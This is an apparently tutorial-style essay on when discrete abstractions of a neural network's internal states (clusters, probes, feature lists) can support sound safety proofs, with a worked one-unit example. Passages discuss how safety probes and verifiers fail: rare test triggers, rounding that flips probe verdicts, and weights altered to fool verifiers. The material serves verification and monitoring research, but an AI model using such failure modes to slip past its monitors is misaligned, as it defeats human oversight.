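# When a discrete abstraction of a neural network's internal states can support a safety claim

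## Background: a network's internal states and how they are grouped

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate vectors, lists of numbers that researchers call activations. A language model produces hundreds or thousands of these numbers at every layer for every token (a word or word fragment), far more than anyone can inspect. Researchers therefore often sort the vectors into a few groups, label each group, and draw an arrow from one label to another wherever the network moved from the first group to the second. The result is a map of the network's internal states with perhaps a dozen groups, some of which may represent states that nobody wants the network to reach.

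Suppose the map contains no path from the starting circle to a harmful one. What follows about the network itself?

A graph of a network's grouped hidden vectors may have no arrow from group A to group B because no input can move the network from a vector in A to one in B, or because no recorded run happened to include such a move. The method in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) feeds random inputs to a trained controller, clusters the resulting hidden vectors, and joins the clusters into a graph. The graph reproduces the collected runs and leaves every transition that no run took undefined. In the experiments, the graph stopped changing after enough runs, which is some evidence that it was complete. But it could also stop changing because random inputs almost never trigger a transition that matters for safety.

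### What counts as a state, and as a step

The idea of an internal state is simplest in a recurrent network, which takes in symbols one at a time and carries a single vector forward, the hidden state. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, use the plainest kind, the Elman network. Its update rule is

new h = σ(W·h + U·x)

where h is the old hidden state, x is a vector for the current symbol, W and U are matrices that training has fixed, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Whatever the network retains of the earlier symbols sits in h. If two different strings lead to exactly the same h, the network will treat every continuation of them identically. A step is one symbol. (Some recurrent networks also carry a separate memory cell, and then the state is the hidden vector and the cell together.)

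What counts as a step is less clear in transformers, the networks behind current language models, because two different things could qualify. Pakniyat (2026) distinguishes them in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…* and criticizes control theory papers for routinely conflating them.

One kind of step is a layer. Each token starts as a vector and passes through a fixed stack of blocks, each of which adds something to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) adopts a description in which the two working parts of a block, the attention heads and the small feed-forward networks (MLPs), read from this stream and write back to it. In GPT-2-small, an early and much-studied language model, the vector has 768 entries and the stack has 12 blocks. The process is deterministic and ends after the twelfth block.

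The other kind of step is generating a token. The top of the stack outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the whole stack again. This loop can repeat for a very long time.

Between two tokens, a transformer's state is its key-value cache, the vectors that the attention heads computed and stored for each earlier token. The latest token's vector at some middle layer is incomplete as a state, because attention also uses earlier tokens. Pakniyat proves that the cache is an exact state, meaning that the cache and the next token together determine the same output as a fresh run over the whole text. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) had earlier described a transformer as a recurrent network whose state gains a row with every token. In GPT-2-small, each row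 has 18,432 numbers across all layers, so a text at the model's limit of 1,024 tokens has a state of nearly 19 million numbers.

A map that groups the layer-6 vectors of the latest token and draws arrows from token to token uses only part of the network's state. Two texts can produce nearly the same vector there, and so get the same label, while differences in the rest of their caches lead to different next states. Such a map can still be useful, but its arrows must include every transition that the rest of the cache could cause.

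A language model with a limited context already has finitely many states, before any grouping. If the software drops the oldest tokens once the text grows too long, then, as Pakniyat notes, generation is a random walk over the finite set of texts that fit. GPT-2-small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives roughly 10 to the power 4,814 texts of full length. These are too many to check exhaustively, so the states are grouped.

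### Three ways to give many vectors one label

The oldest way to group internal states is clustering. An algorithm such as k-means places a chosen number of centre points among the recorded vectors and labels each vector by its nearest centre. According to Ginn and colleagues, Giles and others began clustering the states of recurrent networks in 1991 to recover the finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them) that a network had apparently learned. This worked well on small artificial languages. Researchers now also cluster the states of transformers. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) sorts the activations of a two-layer transformer into four clusters and tests whether they behave like states, and *ReGA* (2025) clusters vectors that represent safety concepts inside a language model. Coverage was a difficulty even in work that was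 not about safety. Ginn and colleagues expected the training strings to miss some possible transitions, so they generated extra strings to fill the gaps.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyber-attacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed. With a single threshold, such a probe sorts every set of activations the layer can produce into two groups, "attack" and "no attack".

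Sparse features give much longer labels. Anthropic (2025) defines features as interpretable building blocks that a model uses in its computations. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The label is then the list of entries in use. A vector might get the label "French text, question" if only those two features are active. The list ignores how strongly each feature is active, so many vectors still share a label. But the number of possible labels grows quickly with the number of features. Thirty features that can each be on or off allow more than a billion labels. The dictionary can also come from the model itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the model's own MLP neurons are as sparse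 a set of building blocks as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Abstraction, concretisation and a rounded bill

Clusters, probes and feature lists all fit one scheme, whose terms come from the study of computer programs. The vector at a chosen point in the network is a *concrete state*, and the label assigned to it is an *abstract state*, or *cell*. The *abstraction function*, alpha, maps a concrete state to its cell. The *concretisation function*, gamma, maps a cell to the set of all concrete states it stands for.

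People tend to forget gamma. For a k-means cluster, gamma returns every point nearer to that centre than to any other. This region is unbounded in some cases, and the recorded vectors may occupy very little of it. For a linear probe that looks at a single vector, gamma returns every vector on one side of a flat boundary. For a feature list, it returns every vector on which the autoencoder would switch on exactly those features. The claim "the network in cell 3 behaves well" could refer to that whole set or only to the few members that appeared in the data, so anyone making it should say which.

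Interpretability research has adapted alpha and gamma. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) likens alpha to a probe, but its gamma returns one representative vector for each abstract state instead of all the vectors in the cell. The representative is put back into the network to see whether the output changes. This is not enough for a claim about the whole cell, since the network can behave well on one vector but not on its neighbours.

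A *safety property* requires that the network never enter certain forbidden states. In *History of Abstract Interpretation*, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021) describe safety for programs as the absence of bugs. A single finite run that reaches a forbidden state disproves a safety property, but harmless runs prove it only if they cover every possibility. The claim also needs a *scope*, a declared set of inputs for which it is supposed to hold.

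Caterina Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* illustrates the remaining terms with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35. To avoid adding cents, a shopper rounds each price up to the next whole euro and gets 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 = €16. The true bill is €14.20.

Here alpha is the rounding, and gamma of "€3" is every price above €2 and up to €3. The rounded total therefore stands for every bill above €12 and up to €16, a range that includes the true bill. This is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains what really happens and possibly other things. For a network, an over-approximation is an abstract model that contains every behaviour of the network in scope, usually along with some that the network does not have.

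Suppose the shopper has €20. The rounded-up total is under €20, so the true bill must be too, and the shopper can ignore the cents. Rounding up is a *sound* abstraction, meaning that any safety property proved of the abstract model also holds of the real system throughout the scope.

If the shopper has only €15, the rounded total of €16 triggers an alarm, even though the real bill would be affordable. This false alarm occurs because rounding includes totals between €15 and €16 that the actual prices never reach. Rounding up to the next half euro instead gives 2.50 + 3 + 4 + 5.50 = €15, which removes the alarm but makes the arithmetic slightly harder.

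An abstraction is *complete* if it loses nothing that bears on the property, so that it never raises a false alarm. Rounding up to whole euros is complete in a shop where every price is a whole number of euros, and incomplete in most others. (The word has two other uses in this area. A "complete verifier" is a program that always reaches a verdict, and a "complete" feature dictionary is one with no features missing.)

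Rounding each price to the nearest euro gives 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = €14, which is closer to the true total than either of the other totals. But this method is unsound, because a shopper with exactly €14 would be twenty cents short. Accuracy and soundness are different, but they are easy to confuse when the abstraction is a state map that predicts the network's behaviour correctly nearly all the time. Such a map may be an excellent description and still omit the one transition that leads to harm.

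Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* classes ordinary debugging as unsound because it leaves out some executions. An abstraction built from recorded runs can be unsound in the same way, since it may omit behaviour that those runs didn't show. Cousot adds that, for programs in general, no automatic tool can be sound, be complete and always finish. Safety work should normally give up completeness, because engineers can investigate the resulting false alarms, whereas an unsound tool may miss a real problem without alerting them.

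### Where these ideas come from

Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation, the general theory of sound approximation for programs, in Grenoble in the 1970s. Giacobazzi and Ranzato trace it to handwritten notes from 1974, in which Radhia Cousot (then Radhia Rezig) worked out the range of values that a program variable could take. A range is an abstraction because it keeps only the lowest and highest possible values. Loops could keep the analysis from finishing. If each pass through a loop can add 2 to a variable that starts at 1, the analysis produces the range from 1 to 1, then 1 to 3, then 1 to 5, and never stops. Radhia Cousot solved this by setting the upper end to infinity when it was growing. The resulting range is crude, but it covers every value the variable could take, and the analysis finishes. A first report followed in September 1975, and the paper that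 researchers generally treat as the field's origin appeared at a conference in Los Angeles in January 1977.

The other source is model checking, in which a program explores every reachable state of a finite model. Real designs have too many states for this, so engineers check a smaller abstract model, which can contain errors that the real design doesn't have. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the removal of these false errors in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. When their program finds a path to an error in the abstract model, it checks whether the real system could follow that path. If not, the path is a *spurious counterexample*, and the program removes it by splitting one of the cells on the path, a step called *refinement*, and tries again. After three refinements, it found a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory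 elements). Clarke and colleagues state that a property that holds in the abstract model also holds in the real design, but a property that fails in the abstract model may still hold in the real design.

The same vocabulary is now used for systems that contain neural networks. *$S^3$* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) requires a sound abstract model to account for every concrete state, every starting state and every one-step move of the real system. Such a model can also include spurious transitions, which the real system never makes and which can make a true property impossible to certify. Smaller cells reduce this problem but make the model bigger, so the available computing power limits how small the cells can be.

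### A network with one unit

Real networks are too large for hand calculation, but one with a single unit has most of the same difficulties. Its hidden state is one number, h, which starts at 0. It accepts three tokens:

- Token 0 sets h to 0.2, whatever h was before.
- Token 1 sets h to ReLU(2h − 0.6) + 0.1.
- Token 2 adds 0.14 to h.

ReLU is the most common nonlinear function in neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A state is unsafe if h is 0.9 or more.

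In the string 0, 2, 1, token 0 sets h to 0.2, and token 2 raises it to 0.34. For token 1, doubling 0.34 and subtracting 0.6 gives 0.08. ReLU does not change this because it is positive, and adding 0.1 gives h = 0.18. So h stays well below 0.9 on this string, which is one of the 27 strings of length three.

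## Stating the safety claim before choosing the abstraction

The string 0, 2, 1 leaves the one-unit network at a harmless 0.18, and none of the other 26 strings of length three takes h above 0.48. A claim about more than these 27 inputs must specify which inputs it covers, which states or outputs count as unsafe, what the labels are supposed to mean, and which version of the network it describes. Anyone who leaves these choices until after building the abstraction may be tempted to settle for whatever claim it happens to support.

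### The scope

The claim that h never reaches 0.9 is true of every string made of tokens 0 and 1, however long, because h then takes only the values 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Adding token 2 makes the claim false, because the string 0, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 moves h through 0.2, 0.34, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.74 to 0.98. With all three tokens, no string of five tokens or fewer gets past 0.76, so the claim holds up to length five and fails at length six.

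For a language model, the scope is usually a list of prompts, the set of all strings, a region of embedding space or a probability distribution.

A safety claim about a list of prompts is the easiest kind to check, because an engineer can run the model on each prompt and look at the result without using an abstraction. The claim covers only those prompts, so it doesn't extend to the same prompts with a typo.

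The broadest safety claim covers all strings. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformer encoders that read a whole text and return one number, and examines whether any input makes a given encoder output 1. If 1 stands for "unsafe", proving the encoder safe means proving that no such input exists. The paper proves that no algorithm can always decide this correctly for a class of encoders modelled on those that theorists commonly study. An algorithm does exist if the inputs have a maximum length, or if the encoder computes with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. But even with a fixed number of bits, no algorithm can be fast on every encoder.

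A sound but incomplete method is still possible, as it is for programs in general, but few people have tried to build one for transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works, all on robustness (whether small changes to an input can change the output).

A region of embedding space lies between these extremes. An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of text. A region might be a ball around one embedding, a box that gives each coordinate a range, or a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains a chosen set of points. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, considered a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. They embedded sentences together with reworded versions, drew a box around each group, and tried to prove that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.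 Convex hulls would fit more tightly, but computing them is infeasible with so many dimensions. Such a proof covers infinitely many vectors, including the embeddings of any untested sentences that fall inside the box.

The difficulty is that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region belong to any real sentence, which Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. Shrinking a ball-shaped region makes it easier to verify but leaves fewer new sentences inside. Boxes drawn around reworded sentences were easier to verify than balls and contained more new sentences.

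A region can also contain the wrong sentences. When a language model reworded a question about whether the chatbot was human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the embedding of that sentence falls inside the verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

A practical advantage of boxes is that software can check whether a new sentence's embedding lies inside the box and rely on the guarantee only if it does. No such check exists for "all the ways of asking whether the chatbot is human", and testing a finite set of rewordings cannot show that a box contains them all.

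### What black-box testing can establish

A black-box verifier chooses inputs and observes outputs but has no access to the model's internals. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that a sound black-box verifier needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of the scope. To see why, suppose a verifier declares a model safe after trying every input except one. A second model could give the same outputs on all the inputs tried and an unsafe output on the last. The verifier would see identical outputs from both models, so it would certify the unsafe one too.

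Even at a length of ten tokens, GPT-2-small has about 10 to the power 47 possible prompts.

A feasible proof therefore has to use some structure, which can come from inside the model. In the one-unit network, a larger h before a step never leads to a smaller h after it, whatever the token, so the proof only needs to track the largest possible h at each length. For lengths one to five, this is 0.2, 0.34, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.76. These five short calculations verify all 243 strings of length five, which a black-box verifier would have to test one by one.

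Structure can also come from the scope. Agarwal and colleagues recommend scopes that follow a rule, such as the set of strings that a finite automaton accepts, because a method can then handle many strings together.

If the scope is a probability distribution, the claim becomes "unsafe behaviour has at most this probability", and random tests can support it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, calls such guarantees more feasible for complex systems. It also warns that they can miss rare events and that the assumed distribution may be wrong.

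*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how much this matters when a trigger for bad behaviour is rare in testing and common in use. One example is a self-driving car that is tested with little snow and then used where it snows constantly. If one test input in a million contains the trigger, random testing needs a million tests on average to find it, and about three million for a 95% chance. Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help in the worst case, when the triggers are scattered unpredictably. Any 100,000 tests then have at most a one in ten chance of finding such a trigger.

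An evaluator with access to the model's internals can use a probe to detect the trigger. For this case, Srivastava derives a sufficient number of samples that depends on the probe's accuracy but not on how rare the trigger was in testing. If the probe is right 90% of the time both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. However, this evaluator is also allowed to sample from real use, which the random tester can't do, so some of the advantage may come from better inputs.

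### The property

"Unsafe" needs a definition that a computer can evaluate on the network's states or outputs, such as "h is 0.9 or more" or "the output contains a phrase from this list". A computer cannot evaluate "the model causes harm" in this way. *Science of Safe AI* describes a similar range of properties, from a drone not hitting the ceiling to avoiding harm in general. It notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no formula.

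Some of what makes an action harmful also lies outside the network. The workshop's participants gave the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. If the network's state is the same in both places, no grouping of its states can separate the harmful spill from the harmless one. The safety claim then has to mention the surroundings or be limited to a narrower property, such as "the robot never tips a full cup".

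Once the property is fixed, no cell should contain both safe and unsafe states. Suppose k-means puts the one-unit network's two cluster centres at 0.2 and 0.98. The boundary is halfway between them, at 0.59, so the safe state 0.62 falls in the same cell as the unsafe state 0.98. Treating the whole cell as safe would be unsound, while treating it as unsafe would be sound but would raise a false alarm about the string 0, 2, 2, 2.

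K-means places its boundaries according to where the recorded vectors lie, so it won't necessarily put one at 0.9. It is better to cut the space at 0.9 first and then divide the two sides further as the proof requires.

### What the labels mean

When a property has no formula, researchers often use a label instead, such as the output of a harm probe. Suppose someone proves that no input in scope takes a model into a state that the probe labels "harm". This proves that the model avoids harmful states only if the probe flags all of them. False alarms would not undermine that conclusion, but misses would. The evidence that a probe has no misses usually comes from a finite set of labelled examples, so the claim about harm is no stronger than that evidence, even if the proof has no gaps.

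In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to prove properties stated in human concepts. They wanted to check an image classifier against rules such as "if the answer is truck, the image shows wheels more strongly than ears". The classifier had no built-in measure of "wheels", so they used CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. They averaged the vectors of several captions about wheels to get a direction for the concept, then measured the strength of "wheels" in an image by how closely the image's vector pointed in that direction. To apply this measure to the classifier, they used training images to fit a linear map from its vectors to CLIP's space.

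This turned each rule into a set of linear inequalities, which a solver could check within seconds. Mangal and colleagues also proved that checking the classifier's last layer was enough, provided the check covered every vector the earlier layers could produce from the images in scope.

Choosing that scope was harder. The set of all possible images was too broad, because most arrays of pixels are meaningless noise. Mangal and colleagues therefore used boxes that ran from the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate among the images the classifier had put in a class. Many rules failed somewhere in these boxes. Smaller boxes, built from groups of images that activated similar neurons, gave milder violations, but every rule held only in boxes that contained a single valid input. They concluded that the properties hold only in small regions.

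They also had to assume that the concept directions mean what their names suggest, and they state that the verification is sound only relative to that interpretation. Their evidence was statistical, with most of the expected rules holding on most test images, except for some rules that involved the concept "text". The map between the two models was also imperfect. The classifier misclassified one photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly when given the image, but as a ship when given the classifier's vector through the map. A concept reading that depends on the classifier's vectors can therefore repeat the classifier's mistakes.

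Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, criticise the use of CLIP because it may have difficulty distinguishing similar terms, such as "circle" and "octagon". They propose attaching a linear probe for each concept to whichever layer represents that concept best, then searching for small changes to an image that break a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign".

A rule can be broken either because the classifier failed to recognise a red octagon or because the probe gave "red" for a sign that the change had turned grey. Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest attacking the concepts, the output and the rule separately to find out which is at fault, and they expect the concepts to be the easier target. Their position paper does not yet include experiments, but the distinction applies to any counterexample that involves a probe.

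### Which network the proof describes

Researchers sometimes simplify a model to make a proof feasible. The theorem then applies only to the simplified model until someone bounds how far the original can differ from it. Nearly every proof about a neural network also makes a less obvious simplification by treating the network's numbers as exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds after almost every operation.

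In the one-unit network, a tiny rounding error can grow until h passes the limit. Suppose h starts at 0.5 instead of 0 and the network receives only token 1. Doubling 0.5, subtracting 0.6 and adding 0.1 gives 0.5 again, so in exact arithmetic h never changes. In double precision, a common 64-bit number format, the next value above 0.5 is larger by 2 to the power −53, roughly 0.0000000000000001. If h starts there, each token 1 doubles its distance from 0.5. After 51 repeats h is 0.75, and after 52 it is 1.0, which is past the limit. Proving a stricter limit, such as 0.89, would allow for an error that stays small, but not for one that doubles at every step.

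Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives slightly different results depending on which two numbers the computer adds first, and graphics chips often change the order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact network but unsound for the deployed one. They tested well-known verifiers on networks they had altered to misbehave only under a particular precision or order of additions. One of these networks classified 98% of test images correctly in one precision and almost none in the other. Every verifier missed the problem in at least two networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already found inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound.

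*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a formally verified program that certifies that no image within a given distance of a test image gets a different label. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none for ordinary test images at the usual distances. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger without changing the certificates. One network altered this way kept 98.33% accuracy, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false.

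Murray handles rounding error by separately bounding how far it can move the outputs and requiring that much extra margin. The resulting program still takes only milliseconds per image. Fixed-point formats, which keep the decimal point in one place, are easier to reason about than floating-point ones. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that each bit of a fixed-point sum depends only on the matching bits and a carry, whereas floating-point numbers first need aligning.

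The most direct measurements for abstractions built on activations come from *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026). Khatri trained 768 probes on three open language models, then changed the number format and the batch size (how many texts the chip processes together). This changed only 0.076% of the probes' classifications on the prompt, but 2.8% by the twentieth generated token.

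Most of that increase arose because rounding occasionally changed which token the model chose, and the two runs then continued with different texts. Where the texts had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts at the twentieth token differed, compared with about 0.15% where they matched. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. The probes detected spam and film-review sentiment. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work on harder cases with smaller margins.

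Most of these changes didn't show up in overall accuracy, because verdicts flipped in both directions and largely cancelled out. A claim about every input can't rely on that cancellation. Khatri also expects cluster-based monitors to be more exposed than probes, because rounding changes which recorded vectors are nearest to a given one. A sound abstraction of the deployed model therefore has to allow both labels for any vector within rounding distance of a boundary, and include every continuation the serving software could produce. Alternatively, the claim can specify the number format, hardware and order of operations, and apply only to systems that match.

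## Proving that the abstraction covers every behaviour

An abstract model with a dozen cells can represent every behaviour of a network with infinitely many possible states and, if the scope has no length limit, infinitely many inputs. To do so, it must pass one check on the network's starting states and another on single steps. Induction then extends the result to runs of any length, so there is no need to examine whole runs.

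### Alpha and gamma on sets of states

Alpha maps one state to one cell, but a proof about all inputs has to handle sets of states, so both maps need a version for sets. Alpha of a set of states S is the set of cells that contain at least one member of S. Gamma of a set of cells T is the set of all states in any of those cells.

Suppose the one-unit network has three cells:

- low: h from 0 up to but not including 0.5
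- middle: h from 0.5 up to but not including 0.9
- high: h of 0.9 or more, which is unsafe

Alpha of {0.1, 0.7} is {low, middle}, and gamma of {low, middle} is every h from 0 up to 0.9. Applying alpha and then gamma turns the two numbers into an infinite set that still contains both.

Two maps of this kind form a *Galois connection* if, for every S and T,

alpha(S) ⊆ T exactly when S ⊆ gamma(T)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The left side compares two short lists of labels, which a computer can do at once. The right side may involve infinitely many vectors. Since the two sides are always true or false together, a proof can work with the labels and still reach a conclusion about the vectors. Ranzato and Tapparo (2004), in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*, explain that alpha(S) is then the best description of S that the cells allow. They also show that any division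 of the states into non-overlapping cells gives a Galois connection. Clusters, thresholded probes and lists of active features all qualify, provided that every state gets exactly one label.

Gamma of a label must contain every state with that label, so a single representative vector is not enough. If gamma of "low" were {0.2}, the state 0.1 would have the label "low" but would not belong to gamma of "low".

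### The start condition and the step condition

Let F(S) be the set of states that the network can reach in one step from a state in S, using any token in scope. For a transformer map that labels only one vector, F has to allow for every key-value cache that could accompany that vector. The abstract model consists of some start cells and, for each cell c, a list N(c) of cells that may come next. It is sound if it meets two conditions:

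- Start: every state in which the network can start lies in a start cell.
- Step: for every cell c, F(gamma(c)) ⊆ gamma(N(c)).

The step condition requires every concrete step from a state in a cell to land in a cell that the abstract model allows next. It is local because it concerns one cell and one step at a time.

The shortest list that meets the step condition is alpha(F(gamma(c))), the cells that the states in cell c reach in one step. Ranzato and Tapparo call this the best correct approximation. Adding cells to this list keeps it sound. Grumberg notes in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* that a model with extra start cells and extra arrows still over-approximates the system and may be easier to build. This is useful for neural networks because the shortest list is usually too hard to compute.

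We prove by induction on n that, after n tokens, the network's state lies in a cell that the abstract model can reach in n moves.

For n = 0, the statement is the start condition. Suppose it holds for some n, so that the network is in a state s inside a cell c that the abstract model can reach in n moves. The next token moves the network from s to a new state s′. Since s belongs to gamma(c), s′ lies in one of the cells in N(c) by the step condition, so the abstract model can reach that cell in n + 1 moves. The statement therefore holds for n + 1 and, by induction, for every n.

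Therefore, if every unsafe state lies in an unsafe cell and the abstract model has no path to an unsafe cell, no input in scope can take the network to an unsafe state. The states in the reachable cells together form an *inductive invariant*, a set that contains the start and that no step leaves.

The induction uses the step condition at every reachable cell, so one missing arrow is enough to invalidate it.

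### The three-cell proof

Let the scope be all strings of tokens 0 and 1, of any length. Token 0 always gives 0.2, which is in the low cell. Token 1 gives ReLU(2h − 0.6) + 0.1, which never decreases as h grows, so the ends of a cell give the ends of its image:

- From low, 2h − 0.6 runs from −0.6 up to 0.4. ReLU turns the negative part into 0, and adding 0.1 gives values from 0.1 up to 0.5, not including 0.5. These are all in the low cell.
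- From middle, the new h runs from 0.5 up to 1.3, which covers all of the middle cell and part of the high one.
- From high, the new h is 1.3 or more, so it stays in the high cell.

| From | Token 0 | Token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| middle | low | middle or high |
| high | low | high |

The network starts at h = 0, in the low cell, and both tokens lead from low back to low. The interval from 0 up to 0.5 is therefore an inductive invariant, and h stays below 0.9 on every string of these two tokens. The proof uses only the first row of the table, but the other rows would matter if the network could start elsewhere. From 0.7, for example, token 1 moves h straight to 0.9.

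If the cut were at 0.6, the low cell would include 0.58, which token 1 moves to 0.66. The abstraction would then need an arrow from low to middle, and since another arrow leads from middle to high, the proof would fail even though the claim is true. Any cut above 0.2 and up to 0.5 works, and refinement can help find one when it isn't obvious from the formula.

For a deployed network, a cut at 0.4 is better than one at 0.5, which leaves no margin for rounding errors. With the cut at 0.4, token 1 maps the interval from 0 to 0.4 into the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, which leaves a margin of 0.1.

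### Arrows that are possible and arrows that someone recorded

When token 2 is included, the low cell gains an arrow to middle, because adding 0.14 to a low state can give anything from 0.14 up to 0.64. The middle cell gains another arrow to high. The abstraction now has a path from the start to the unsafe cell, and the network can actually reach that cell, since the string 0, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 takes h to 0.98.

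Suppose an engineer instead builds the map from recorded runs of all 363 strings of one to five tokens. The largest h in any of these runs is 0.76. The map therefore has arrows within and between low and middle but none to high, so it contains no path to the unsafe cell. It agrees with every run, yet the claim fails at six tokens.

The sound table has an arrow from middle to high because at least one state in the middle cell can make that move. For example, token 2 takes 0.8 to 0.94. The table includes this arrow even if no run has visited 0.8, whereas the recorded map includes an arrow only if a run made the move.

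A recorded map can omit possible runs, and it can also include paths that the network cannot follow, even though each arrow in them was recorded. The recordings include token 2 moving h from 0.48 to 0.62, so the map has a token-2 arrow from low to middle. If every path in the map were a possible run, token 2 alone could take the network from its start to the middle cell. But from the start, token 2 only moves h from 0 to 0.14, which is still in the low cell.

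### Why "never" transfers and "can" does not

Grumberg explains the asymmetry through *simulation*. One model simulates another if their initial states correspond, corresponding states have the same labels, and the first model can match every step of the second. A sound abstract model simulates the network, so any claim about all behaviours that holds in the abstract model also holds in the network. Examples of such claims are "h never reaches 0.9" and "every run eventually stops".

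Claims that something can happen do not transfer from the abstract model to the network, because the model may have behaviours that the network lacks. Grumberg's example is an American traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. Merging green and yellow into one cell, "go", gives that cell an arrow to itself, because yellow follows green. The abstract light can then stay on "go" forever, which the real light never does.

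An engineer might want to show that an operator can always bring a system back to a safe state. A path in an over-approximation doesn't prove this, because the proof needs arrows that every state in a cell can take, and an over-approximation can include arrows that only some states can take. Token 0 moves every middle state of the one-unit network to 0.2, so its arrow from middle to low supports the claim that the operator can return h to the low cell. Token 1's arrow from middle to high holds for only some middle states, because the token moves 0.8 to 1.1 but 0.6 only to 0.7.

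Grumberg also describes three-valued models, which both over-approximate and under-approximate the system. Checking a claim on such a model gives true, false or unknown. A true or false result also holds for the real system, including for "can" claims, and unknown means that the cells are too coarse. However, these models need their own definitions and algorithms.

### Bounding the image of a cell

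A layer with hundreds of inputs has no shortcut like checking two endpoints. Even for ReLU networks, exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers therefore compute a simple shape guaranteed to contain the image of a cell. The abstract model gets an arrow from that cell to every cell the shape touches. These arrows cover every transition the network can make, though they may also include some it cannot.

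A small layer shows how the common shapes compare. Two inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between −1 and 1. The layer and its output are

y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2

output = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2)

The output's actual range is 0 to 2. The output never decreases as x1 increases, and when x1 is 1 it equals (1 + x2) + (1 − x2), which is always 2.

*Intervals* keep only a lowest and a highest value for each number. Both y1 and y2 run from −2 to 2, so each ReLU gives 0 to 2 and the output's interval is 0 to 4. An output of 4 would need x2 to be both 1 and −1. The interval includes 4 because intervals don't record that y1 and y2 depend on the same x2.

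*Linear relaxations* keep that connection by bounding each ReLU between straight lines. If y runs from a negative number a to a positive number b, then

ReLU(y) ≤ b(y − a)/(b − a)

The upper bound is the line that joins the ReLU's values at a and b, which here is y/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two units gives an upper bound of (y1 + y2)/2 + 2. In this sum x2 cancels to leave x1 + 2, so the output is at most 3. The lower bound can be any line c·y with c between 0 and 1, and c = 0 gives an output of at least 0. The tools DeepPoly and CROWN work this way. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient descent to choose c for each unit, which is safe because every c in that range gives a sound bound.

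*Zonotopes* write each number as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. The first ReLU becomes y1/2 + 1/2 + e1/2, where the new unknown e1 covers the error from approximating the ReLU with a straight line. The second ReLU takes the same form, with its own unknown e2. The sum is x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound matches that of the linear relaxation, but the lower bound is looser. Combining the zonotope with the intervals gives 0 to 3.

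Checking the claim that the output stays below 3.5 would thus give a false alarm with intervals, while linear bounds would prove the claim. The output also stays below 2.5, but none of these bounds proves it.

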